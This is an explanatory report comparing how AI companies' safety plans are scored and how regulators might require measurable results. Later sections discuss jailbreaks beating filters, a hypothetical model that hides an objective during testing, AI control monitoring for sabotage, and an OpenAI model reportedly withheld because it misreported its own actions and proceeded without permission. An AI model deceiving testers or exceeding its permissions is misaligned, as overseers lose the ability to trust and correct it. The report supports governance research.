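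Some plans also tie a company's standards to those of its competitors. Meta's highest threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had built an equally dangerous model without them. Under clauses like these, a company can justify relaxing its protections because a competitor has relaxed its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has noted the opposite problem, that a company with fixed thresholds could fall behind less careful competitors.

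### Commitments that weakened in revision

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their plans while SaferAI was scoring them, so the researchers could compare the old and new texts. In February 2025, xAI's draft committed it to having outside red teams test its safeguards. The August version said only that xAI might give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became "we may notify".

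Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's plan put a number on one of its thresholds for automated AI research, giving the example of a model that doubled the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress. Version 3.0 referred only to substantial acceleration "from historical rates". Version 2.0 also named three internal councils that oversaw the plan, while version 3.0 referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". The researchers lowered both companies' scores on the criteria these changes affected.

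Two companies are too few to establish a trend, and a company can simplify its public document while improving its internal practice. Some of the original commitments may have been poorly designed. Stelling and colleagues object mainly to the lack of explanation. Without a list of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. They contrast this with Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its promise to pause alone and published its reasoning at length. California's rule that large developers must justify material changes should make unexplained revisions less common.

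The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades that the nonprofit publishes twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable alternative.

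SaferAI's study does not cover most of this. It scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which still contained the promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the study's figures are best read as describing the plans as they stood in 2025.

### What the weights decide

With four equal weights, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33%. The lead comes from governance, where Anthropic is 14 points ahead. Suppose the researchers had made governance count half as much as each of the other dimensions, on the view that good safeguards matter more than good committees. Anthropic's score would be:

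(26 + 21 + 41 + 0.5 × 49) ÷ 3.5 = 32%

OpenAI's would be:

(32 + 28 + 38 + 0.5 × 35) ÷ 3.5 = 33%

OpenAI would now lead, even though neither plan had changed. The two companies swap places when governance gets less than about 71% of the weight given to each of the other dimensions, and there is no agreed way to decide whether governance should get that little weight.

Other results don't depend on the weights. OpenAI outscores nine of the other eleven companies in all four dimensions, so no weighting could put any of those nine ahead of it. Anthropic also outscores seven companies in all four. SaferAI's study is therefore good evidence that these two companies had more complete plans than most of their peers, but it offers almost no evidence about which of the two was better. Several totals, including Anthropic's, differ by a point between the study's main table and its appendix.

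The commitment to halt development when protections fall short has a surprisingly low weight of about 3.3%, less than the 5% for explaining why the plan leaves out certain risks. The commitment makes up 20% of one part of the analysis dimension, that part makes up 65% of the dimension, and the dimension makes up a quarter of the total (0.2 × 0.65 × 0.25).

Anthropic scored 50% on the commitment to halt. If its 2026 revision had lost all that credit and changed nothing else, its total would have fallen by about 1.6 points. The AI Safety Index reviewers regarded the same change as a serious blow to safety plans in general. Because this criterion has little effect on the total, its individual score is more useful to readers who think a plan depends above all on its promise to stop.

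### An earlier rubric

SaferAI's method examines in detail a fairly narrow question, what a company has committed to in writing. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had proposed a broader method, with seven criteria divided into 21 indicators. Graders mark each criterion from A to F.

| Category | Criterion | What graders judge |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | How likely the plan is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it |
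| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether the plan accounts for uncertainty |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How difficult the commitments are to meet |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely the company is to meet them |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether the staff who carry out the plan have the power to do so |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them |
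| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether third parties scrutinise the plan |

In the rubric, effectiveness means the plan's adequacy. To grade credibility, for instance, a reviewer would look for a clear causal path from the plan's threat models, thresholds, tests and safeguards to an acceptable level of risk. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes.

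A plan could follow every current best practice and still get a poor grade for credibility. In an example from Alaga and colleagues, an ideal plan might rule out training any frontier model until the developer could formally verify that it was safe. SaferAI's best-practice score can't account for this possibility, because it only combines commitments companies have already made.

There are three proposed ways to apply the rubric. In a survey, independent researchers grade the plan on their own. In a Delphi study, graders fill in a survey, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades. In an audit, a third party grades the plan after seeing confidential information and speaking to key staff. An auditor would have the best evidence on compliance and empowerment, which are hard to judge from a published document. A survey would be easier to keep independent of the company.

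The paper only proposes the rubric, and the grades it shows are invented samples. It lists six weaknesses. Because the questions are broad, graders may score inconsistently, few people have the expertise to grade credibly, and neighbouring grades may be hard to tell apart. The rubric also contains no sample commitments, so a company graded D might not know what to change. Its criteria are probably incomplete, and they are not weighted, even though some surely matter more than others.

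SaferAI's more specific criteria avoid some of these problems because they are narrower. A reviewer can check whether a plan names a risk officer far more easily than whether the plan would prevent a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues expect that a plan that scores well on their criteria would also score well on broader ones, but they have not tested this.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies as a whole, and their safety plans are only one part of the grade. The fourth edition of its assessment, from July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

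The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent a survey to the nine companies, and five returned it. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the domains that matched their expertise. The experts graded against absolute standards and could weight the indicators within a domain as they chose. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

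| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade for safety plan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F |

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, and xAI was 0.05 short of a D-. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

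For safety plans, the institute used SaferAI's four dimensions and some of its evidence but left the grading to its own experts. The experts placed Anthropic first, despite criticising its retreat on pausing, because its plan had the most detailed definitions, thresholds and threat models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published plan but received a D- partly because they have dedicated safety teams, so a "safety framework" grade in this index can reflect more than the framework's text.

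The index used version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, so neither assessment covers the current version, 3.4.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study but well below it elsewhere. The comparison below adds grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and from AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, last updated in September 2025.

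| Assessment | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI study, plans only | 20% | 21% |
| AI Safety Index 2025, plans only | D+ | D+ |
| AI Safety Index 2025, overall | C- | D |
| AI Safety Index 2026, plans only | C | C- |
| AI Safety Index 2026, overall | C | D+ |
| AI Lab Watch, overall | 20% | 5% |

Reviewers disagree mostly about what to assess. When they look only at the plans, the two companies' scores are close or equal. When they add other evidence, Google DeepMind scores higher. In the 2025 index, it got a B for information sharing, while Meta got a D, and it also did better on risk assessment and current harms. AI Lab Watch also assesses much more than the plans.

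In its 2024 ratings, SaferAI considered everything a company had published, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. It later restricted itself to the safety plans for three reasons. A plan is a continuing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did only once. Large companies also publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage. Finally, reports on models vary too much in detail to compare consistently. These are good reasons for a study of commitments, but the restriction excludes work that may make a company's models safer.

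Meta's small lead comes from the wording of the plans. Meta described how it models threats and gave concrete scenarios for each catastrophic outcome, which earned it 41% for risk modelling against Google DeepMind's 13%. It also made more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary phrases. But doubling the weight on risk treatment would put Google DeepMind ahead, by about 22% to 21%.

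The 2026 index assessed newer plans from both companies, including one that Meta published in April 2026. The index's experts praised Meta's threat modelling but thought its treatment of chemical and biological risks was inadequate. A company's rank may change between assessments because of a new plan, different evidence or different judges, so a reader has to rule out the last two before concluding that the company has improved.

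Stelling and colleagues describe the assessments as complementary because they measure different things. That is fair if people use each for its own purpose. A regulator enforcing a law about the contents of plans needs scores for plans. Someone deciding which company takes safety more seriously would learn more from the broader index.

### Writing, practice and gaming

The main objection to scoring plans is that companies get credit for what they write, regardless of what they do. A careful company with a short plan can score below a careless one with a long plan. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its plan to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests. They also admit that their criteria detect whether a process exists but not whether it is any good. A company could earn a high score for defining a capability threshold even if it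 set the threshold far too high.

The researchers reply that they chose practices which companies ought to document in public, so a low score still reveals a fault in the plan. A detailed promise may expose a company to legal liability, but they consider that part of a plan's purpose. This is a reasonable defence of the scores as a measure of public commitments, but not as a measure of safety. The researchers say that only independent auditing could show whether a company does more or less than it has written.

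The AI Safety Index partly meets the objection by including benchmark results, incidents and outside testing. The difference seems to matter, since four of the five companies with published plans scored higher on their plans than overall, although very low grades for existential safety explain part of that gap. The institute also depends on companies for much of its evidence. It says it cannot verify their individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

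Companies that know the criteria can write their plans to satisfy them. In SaferAI's table, OpenAI scored 50% for explaining why it excludes certain risks. It could gain up to 2.5 points by explaining this better, more than enough to overtake Anthropic without changing any safeguards. The explanation might be useful, but it would not justify calling OpenAI's plan safer than before.

Alaga and colleagues argue that publishing grades may lead companies that want to look responsible to compete to improve their plans, and that outside graders can expose companies that exaggerate. Their rubric also has a separate criterion for how likely a company is to comply, so impressive promises don't guarantee a high overall grade. SaferAI's researchers concede that public scoring may encourage companies to make promises mainly for reputation, and they hope legal penalties will bring promises and conduct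 closer together.

Fines for breaking a plan encourage companies to write vaguely, while scores encourage them to be specific. These pressures partly balance, so a company subject to both has some reason to make precise promises that it expects to keep. But a company below the legal size threshold can still score points for promises it never has to honour, and fines don't deter companies from making precise promises that are easy to keep but of little use.

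### How much depends on the judges

SaferAI's researchers accept that reasonable people can disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. They guard against this with detailed criteria, several reviewers and published reasons. There is some evidence of how much the scores can still change. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI had already scored plans on 65 criteria in July 2025. A scoring sheet from that month, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), has nearly the same criteria and weights as the later study.

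On that sheet, OpenAI scored 27% for risk identification, and in the later study it scored 32%. Its plan dates from April 2025, so the text was presumably the same both times. The score for covering known risks rose from 50% to 75%, and the score for explaining exclusions rose from 10% to 50%. The later readings may well be better, but the difference adds more than a point to OpenAI's total, as much as the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

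Governance scores look steadier. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gave Anthropic 48%, and the later study gave it 49%. But the later study scored Anthropic 25 points higher for naming who is responsible for each risk and 25 points lower for its emergency procedures. Averaging over many criteria hides this kind of disagreement, so the totals are more reliable than the individual scores.

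The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a similar tension in its index between letting experts use their discretion and keeping their grades consistent. It publishes the evidence the experts saw and some of their comments, but not their individual grades, so readers cannot tell whether a C means that every expert gave a C or that some gave a B and others a D. SaferAI's approach is better on this point because anyone who disputes one of its 780 scores can read the passage and reasoning behind it, change the score and recalculate the total.

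## Setting required results instead of required steps

Reviewers who score a plan have to judge its wording. Under a performance-based requirement, they instead judge whether the developer achieved a required result, such as keeping the share of harmful requests that get past a model's filters within a set limit. Better drafting or an extra committee then helps the developer only if it improves that result.

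Setting required results works only if somebody can measure them before a disaster happens. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed method for doing this, which Stelling and colleagues later drew on for SaferAI's scores.

### From a tolerance to an if-then rule

The scheme starts with a risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues prefer to state it as a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as a limit on the yearly chance of a certain amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a described scenario with a numerical probability. Their example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

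Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through democratic procedures, as happens in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Until AI has a regulator that sets such a figure, they want developers to set and publish their own. They argue that a developer without a stated tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies how much risk it accepts, but outsiders can't see it. All twelve plans in SaferAI's study scored badly on this point.

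The next step is to build a risk model, which describes step by step how an AI system could lead to the harm. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power combine event trees, which trace the consequences of a first failure, with fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes. A risk model for cyberattacks might include a step in which criminals use a language model to find a security flaw. Experts then estimate the probability of each step. They might identify the tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, the results of a test made of those tasks would give some indication of real danger.

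The developer also needs two measurable proxies. A key risk indicator measures the danger, usually by a model's score on a test of dangerous capability. A key control indicator measures the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its restrictions) that succeed or the level of security around the model's weights.

The developer sets a threshold for the risk indicator and another for the control indicator. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, must have its weights secured to level 3 on RAND's scale. This rule is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

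Once a developer knows any two of the tolerance, the capability and the required control, it can work out the third. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice a developer may have to ask how capable a model it can build with the safeguards it has. If it can't reach the required level of control, it must pause development until it can. It can do most of this work before the final training run, when it is under less pressure to meet a release date. During training and after release, it keeps measuring both indicators.

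### A worked example

Suppose a regulator requires the chance of someone using a model to carry out a chemical attack that kills more than 50 people to stay below 1 in 1,000 a year. Both numbers are invented.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Tolerance: yearly chance of such an attack | 1 in 1,000 |
| People who seek the model's help with such an attack each year | 20 |
| Chance that a person who gets the help succeeds, having had no chance without it | 1 in 100 |
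| Requests each person makes in a year | 50 |

With no safeguards, all 20 people would get the help, and the chance of at least one attack would be about 18% a year. The developer therefore needs a filter. If q is the chance that any one of these people gets past it during the year, the tolerance requires:

20 × q × 0.01 ≤ 0.001, so q ≤ 0.005

Each person may have at most a 1 in 200 chance of success over a year of trying. Dividing that by the 50 requests gives the permitted failure rate for a single request:

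0.005 ÷ 50 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The if-then rule would then require a model that can give this help to have a filter that lets through no more than 1 in 10,000 requests for it. If people who got help from a more capable model succeeded 1 time in 10, the permitted rate would fall to 1 in 100,000.

The permitted rate would fall just as far if 200 people sought help each year instead of 20, and nobody knows how many would. The estimates in a real risk model could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Campos and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet understand well enough how AI could cause harm, and that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of control keeps the risk below the tolerance.

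The calculation is still useful because it makes disagreements easier to locate. A critic who thinks 1 in 10,000 is too lax can say which row of the table is wrong. The same critic would find much less to dispute in a promise to minimise the risk sufficiently.

### The cost of proof

A developer with a permitted failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has to show that its filter meets it. Suppose testers send n harmful requests and the filter stops them all. If the true failure rate is p and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies:

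(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small rates p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure raises that number considerably.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
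|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

A filter that meets the requirement can still fail this test. One that lets through 1 request in 20,000 is twice as good as required, but it has only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A filter would need to be ten times better than required to have roughly a three in four chance of passing.

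Software can easily send 30,000 requests, but someone has to decide whether each answer was harmful. An expert who spent ten minutes on each answer would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A developer could use another AI model to judge the answers, but would have to show that this model rarely misses a harmful one.

This problem is much harder in aviation. Directly proving that failures occur less than once per billion hours would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of separate parts. An AI developer could try something similar with two filters. If each lets through 1 harmful request in 100 and their failures are unrelated, only 1 in 10,000 will get past both, and 300 trials of each filter could establish its rate. But their failures may well be related, since a disguise that gets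 a request past one filter may also get it past the other.

### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the filter will receive in use. Neither assumption is likely to hold when people are trying to defeat the filter.

Testers who need 30,000 harmful requests will probably write far fewer and have software reword them. Suppose they write 100 requests and produce 300 versions of each. If the filter treats all versions of a request alike, the test contains only about 100 independent trials. A test with no failures would then show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, 300 times the permitted rate.

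Attackers also learn from refusals and keep changing their requests until they find a weakness. A test with a fixed set of requests estimates how often the filter fails on average, but doesn't account for this adaptation. A method that works once will often work again, and the attacker can share it with others.

In the worked example, suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody publishes a method that gets past the filter every time. All 20 people could then get the help, and the chance of at least one attack would be 18%. This possibility adds about 1.8 percentage points to the yearly risk, which is 18 times the tolerance, even if the filter had passed all 30,000 trials.

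A more realistic trial would be a whole campaign, in which a skilled team spends days or weeks trying to get through. But the example allows each attacker only a 1 in 200 chance of success, so the developer would need about 600 failed campaigns to show it had met that limit. Thirty failed campaigns would show only that the chance was below about 10%.

Developers can supplement these tests by looking for failures after release. Campos and colleagues suggest counting the jailbroken interactions with a model each month. A requirement could also limit how long a known bypass remains open, since attackers can do more with a bypass the longer it works. However, developers can collect this evidence only once the model is in use, and their counts will miss any jailbreaks they don't notice.

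### Experience in other industries

Performance-based rules are popular with governments, but Coglianese (2017) found in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that the reasons for preferring them were still largely theoretical. They can work badly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Their effects also depend on how closely the measured outcome matches the real goal, and on who has to prove compliance.

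A firm may meet the stated goal at the expense of something the regulator forgot to include. Coglianese gives an example in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review. American regulators required medicine containers that children could not open. Manufacturers complied, but adults found the containers hard to open too, and many left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. An AI developer could similarly meet a 1 in 10,000 limit by refusing almost every question about chemistry. A regulator would therefore need a second limit, on how often the filter blocks legitimate requests.

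Firms can also cheat on tests. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxide for seven years with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Coglianese and Nash write in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the scandal led to a $14.7 billion judgment and closely resembled an earlier one. In 1998, the leading makers of heavy diesel engines agreed to pay $83 million after the US Environmental Protection Agency sued them over emissions. In both cases the regulator had a clear numerical limit, but its test did not reliably measure what vehicles emitted on the road.

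New Zealand's experience with buildings is the best-known failure of this kind of rule. In 1993 the country replaced its prescriptive building code with a performance-based one to encourage innovation and efficiency (Layton, *Regulating the Building Industry*). Builders adopted a Mediterranean style with continuous outer cladding, untreated timber frames and no drainage gap behind the cladding. Water got in and the frames rotted. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites estimates of between 22,000 and 89,000 affected homes and a liability of NZ$11.3 billion. The problem came from several changes the industry made at different times, each of which removed a defence against damp that earlier houses had relied on.

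The political scientist Peter May explains how regulators missed it in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004). Local authorities and private certifiers could approve new methods but did not know how to judge their performance. Developers could choose between a council and a private certifier, and could build where the rules were applied most lightly, so standards of approval fell. The code also included too little about keeping out moisture, and the law did not specify inspections during construction.

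Whether prescriptive rules would have prevented the damage is less clear. May notes that similar cladding problems arose in Vancouver and parts of the United States, but thinks a prescriptive system would probably have caught the problem before it became a crisis. Two official inquiries still supported the performance-based approach, although New Zealand made its rules more prescriptive in 2004. Zuccollo and Hensen cite Layton's rough estimate of the net cost, about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 terms. A productivity gain of 1.8% a year from the performance-based rules would have offset that cost, so they consider the evidence of an overall loss inconclusive.

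Even if the country benefited overall, the people who took the risks did not bear most of the cost. Many of the builders and architects had traded through limited companies that no longer existed, and local authorities paid much of the bill until the central government stepped in. An AI regulator could face the same difficulty with a small developer whose model caused more damage than the company was worth. The regulator would also need staff who could tell whether an unfamiliar safeguard worked, since a developer free to choose its own methods may choose one that nobody has tested.

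Nuclear power offers some support for numerical goals. Campos and colleagues cite it as an industry with defined levels of acceptable risk. May describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began in 2000 to direct its inspectors towards the greatest risks and the plants with poor records, using indicators such as unplanned shutdowns. This targeting was useful because routine inspections of a typical two-reactor plant took about 5,000 hours a year.

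However, May does not show that the numbers made reactors safer. In a survey of the Commission's staff, 60% of respondents thought the new approach would reduce safety margins. Plant security and emergency planning were also extremely difficult to assess with probabilistic methods. That difficulty matters for AI because misuse is largely a security problem, in which the danger comes from people who respond to the defences.

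Officials may also be reluctant to state a tolerance. May cites a survey in which only 20% of officials who help write building codes were comfortable naming an acceptable number of deaths for a risk analysis.

### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

Testers can observe when the filter in the worked example fails. Other results that a regulator might want to require, such as a model having no hidden objectives, are much harder to observe. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests can never establish results of this kind, however well designed the tests are.

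They compare two models. One has an objective that it conceals whenever it is tested, and the other has no such objective. Both produce the same test results, so a reviewer cannot use the results to tell the models apart. Running more tests does not help, because they will keep producing the same results.

The strength of this argument depends on how well a model can conceal its objectives. Suppose a reviewer initially sees a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would always pass the tests, a clean result leaves that chance at 5%, however many tests were run. If the tests would expose such a model nine times out of ten, a clean result reduces the chance to about 0.5%. Models may behave differently during tests than in ordinary use, so a reviewer cannot assume that the tests are this reliable.

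Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient for showing that a capability is present, or for measuring bias and resistance to specified attacks. Such tests are therefore sufficient for a claim about a filter's failure rate on a defined set of requests, but not for a claim that a model is free of deception or hidden objectives.

They want developers to add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect something in a model's internal activity. In research they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators rarely have the access needed to run such probes.

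Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a voluntary trial in which an outside verifier would reproduce the developer's results in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome, even if the results did not hold up. The verifier would check a probe, as well as an experiment that alters parts of the model's internal activity to see which cause a behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They think parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest ones.

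This evidence could be no more reliable than the tests it supplements. A probe may give the same result every time and still detect the wrong thing. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They reply that three different kinds of evidence are harder to fool than one, and that if the trial fails, governments should ask developers to substantiate less.

The paper's central argument is sound within limits, but its title overstates what the law now requires. SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to catastrophic risk and publish summaries of their assessments, not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu infer that stronger requirement from what they think a meaningful assessment would have to show. They checked only four of the 21 laws and other instruments in their survey against the original texts, and they wrongly describe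 one of those four, SB 53, as having no civil penalties. Their argument is more useful as a warning to people drafting performance-based rules not to require results that nobody can check.

Defenders of behavioural testing point out that regulators accept probabilistic evidence for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they operate in. Frontier AI has no comparable limits yet.

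A regulator could instead require a result that does not depend on knowing a model's objectives. In an approach researchers call AI control, a developer assumes that its model might be hostile, and restricts and monitors it so that it cannot do serious damage. Testers can have a model attempt sabotage and measure how often the monitoring catches it. Seth and Sankarapu object that this addresses a different question from the one in the laws, but a regulator writing a new requirement can choose which question to address. The harder problem is that the attacker would be the model itself, which might adapt as human attackers do.

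### Risk measured against competitors

A risk tolerance can be absolute, like the limit of 1 in 1,000 in the worked example, or relative to what is already available. Pistillo (2025) reports in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* that several researchers have called for precise numerical thresholds and for limits on absolute risk above a given baseline, partly so that outsiders can check them. He also cites British government advice that thresholds should be specific enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has met them.

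Some developers have instead tied their limits to competitors' products, as Meta and Anthropic did in the plans that SaferAI scored. A reasonable argument for this is that if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, a developer that withholds its model may lose customers without making anyone much safer.

Small increases in risk add up. Suppose a regulator lets each new model raise the yearly chance of a disaster by at most 0.05 percentage points, compared with the models already on sale. After twenty releases, that chance could be one percentage point higher, even if every developer followed the rule.

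A fixed point of comparison, such as the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI uses, prevents this drift because competitors' later releases do not change it. But it may require a developer to guard against help that is already freely available.

An absolute tolerance creates a different problem when there are several developers. Campos and colleagues define it as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, but they also describe each developer as spending a risk budget. If ten developers each used a budget of 1 in 1,000, the combined risk could be close to 1 in 100. Somebody would have to divide the total among them, and no developer has the authority to do that.

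### OpenAI's two Astra decisions

In 2026 OpenAI made two decisions that resemble parts of this scheme, the first of which concerned the model it released as GPT-6 Astra. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted before it had proof of danger, so testing had to show that the model was below the threshold.

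OpenAI released the model on 3 September after concluding that it met the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the model, if given suitable tools and access, could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them, with nobody directing each step. OpenAI says it significantly strengthened its protections in response. This is an if-then rule with a published trigger, but the April 2025 version of OpenAI's plan sets no numerical target for how well the protections must work.

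Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission or turned to outside tools that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

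OpenAI based this decision on results, withholding the model because of how it behaved in tests even though it was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help. The deception found in those tests does not refute Seth and Sankarapu, who accept that tests can show that something is present. They say they would reconsider if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural evidence alone, and one model that misreported its actions falls well short of that standard.

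Outsiders could not fully check the decision. Six days before the news broke, OpenAI (2026) updated the change log in GPT-6 Astra's system card, the report that accompanies a model. The entry said that OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. Those results give outsiders a point of comparison, but to judge whether GPT-6.1 should have passed, they would also need GPT-6.1's results, the level OpenAI required and its reasons for choosing that level.

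Jain's explanation suggests that OpenAI judged the model at least partly against its predecessor. Requiring each model to behave no worse than the last prevents backsliding, but it also keeps whatever risk the company accepted last time. A model that can work longer without help may do more damage even if it exceeds its instructions no more often than its predecessor.

OpenAI gave up a product launch, so outsiders have little reason to suspect that it set its standard too low in this case. They have more reason to question the standard when a model passes, because the company then benefits from its own judgement. A regulator also cannot tell from the public explanation whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind would have withheld a model with the same results.

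## Combining a fixed minimum with the developer's own methods

A regulator can combine listing steps with requiring results. Under this mixed approach, it fixes the parts of a plan that it can specify now and lets the developer choose and justify the rest. The four main designs differ in what the regulator fixes.

| Design | The regulator fixes | The developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | A floor that every plan must reach | Everything above the floor |
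| Named measures with alternatives | A list of measures and the purpose of each | Whether to follow the list or show that something else serves the purpose equally well |
| Hazard levels | Levels of danger and the safeguards that go with each | How to build and run those safeguards |
| Safety case | The structure of the argument that a system is safe enough | The argument's content and evidence |

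### A minimum standard that can rise

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which criticised SB 53 for not requiring plans to meet any level of sufficiency, published its own proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. Under the proposal, a federal regulator would set minimum standards and each developer would write a plan that meets them. It would cover companies that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore need a plan under ARI's proposal but not under the state laws.

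Each plan would address weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, the developer would explain how it tests for the danger and why those tests are sufficient. It would also define its thresholds in terms of model behaviour or test results, and say when it would notify the government. Unlike the state laws, the blueprint requires the plan to include conditions for stopping.

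A reviewer would check separately whether the plan meets the federal minimum and whether the developer follows the plan. If a developer promises more than the minimum, the reviewer holds it to the higher promise. That gives a cautious company a reason to promise only the minimum. To address this, ARI would let the regulator periodically raise the minimum, based on developers' commitments, outside research and examiners' findings. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if the science improved, but could not reduce the required margin of safety.

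If one developer succeeds with a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require it of everyone. A company with a cheap and effective safeguard might welcome this, because its competitors would have to adopt it too, but a company with an expensive one might prefer not to disclose how well it works.

Under the blueprint, if a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute, so delay would hurt the developer more than the regulator. For unforeseen dangers, senior officials could order a halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Developers would also report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, since faster research could make the standards outdated before the next review.

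ARI would leave the regulator to decide where the minimum lies, which is the hardest part. The blueprint lists the subjects of the standards but gives no failure rate, level of security or tolerable risk. If the first set of plans is weak, the regulator will have little good practice to draw on, but ARI insists that it use its own judgement instead of averaging what companies already do.

### Named measures and equivalent alternatives

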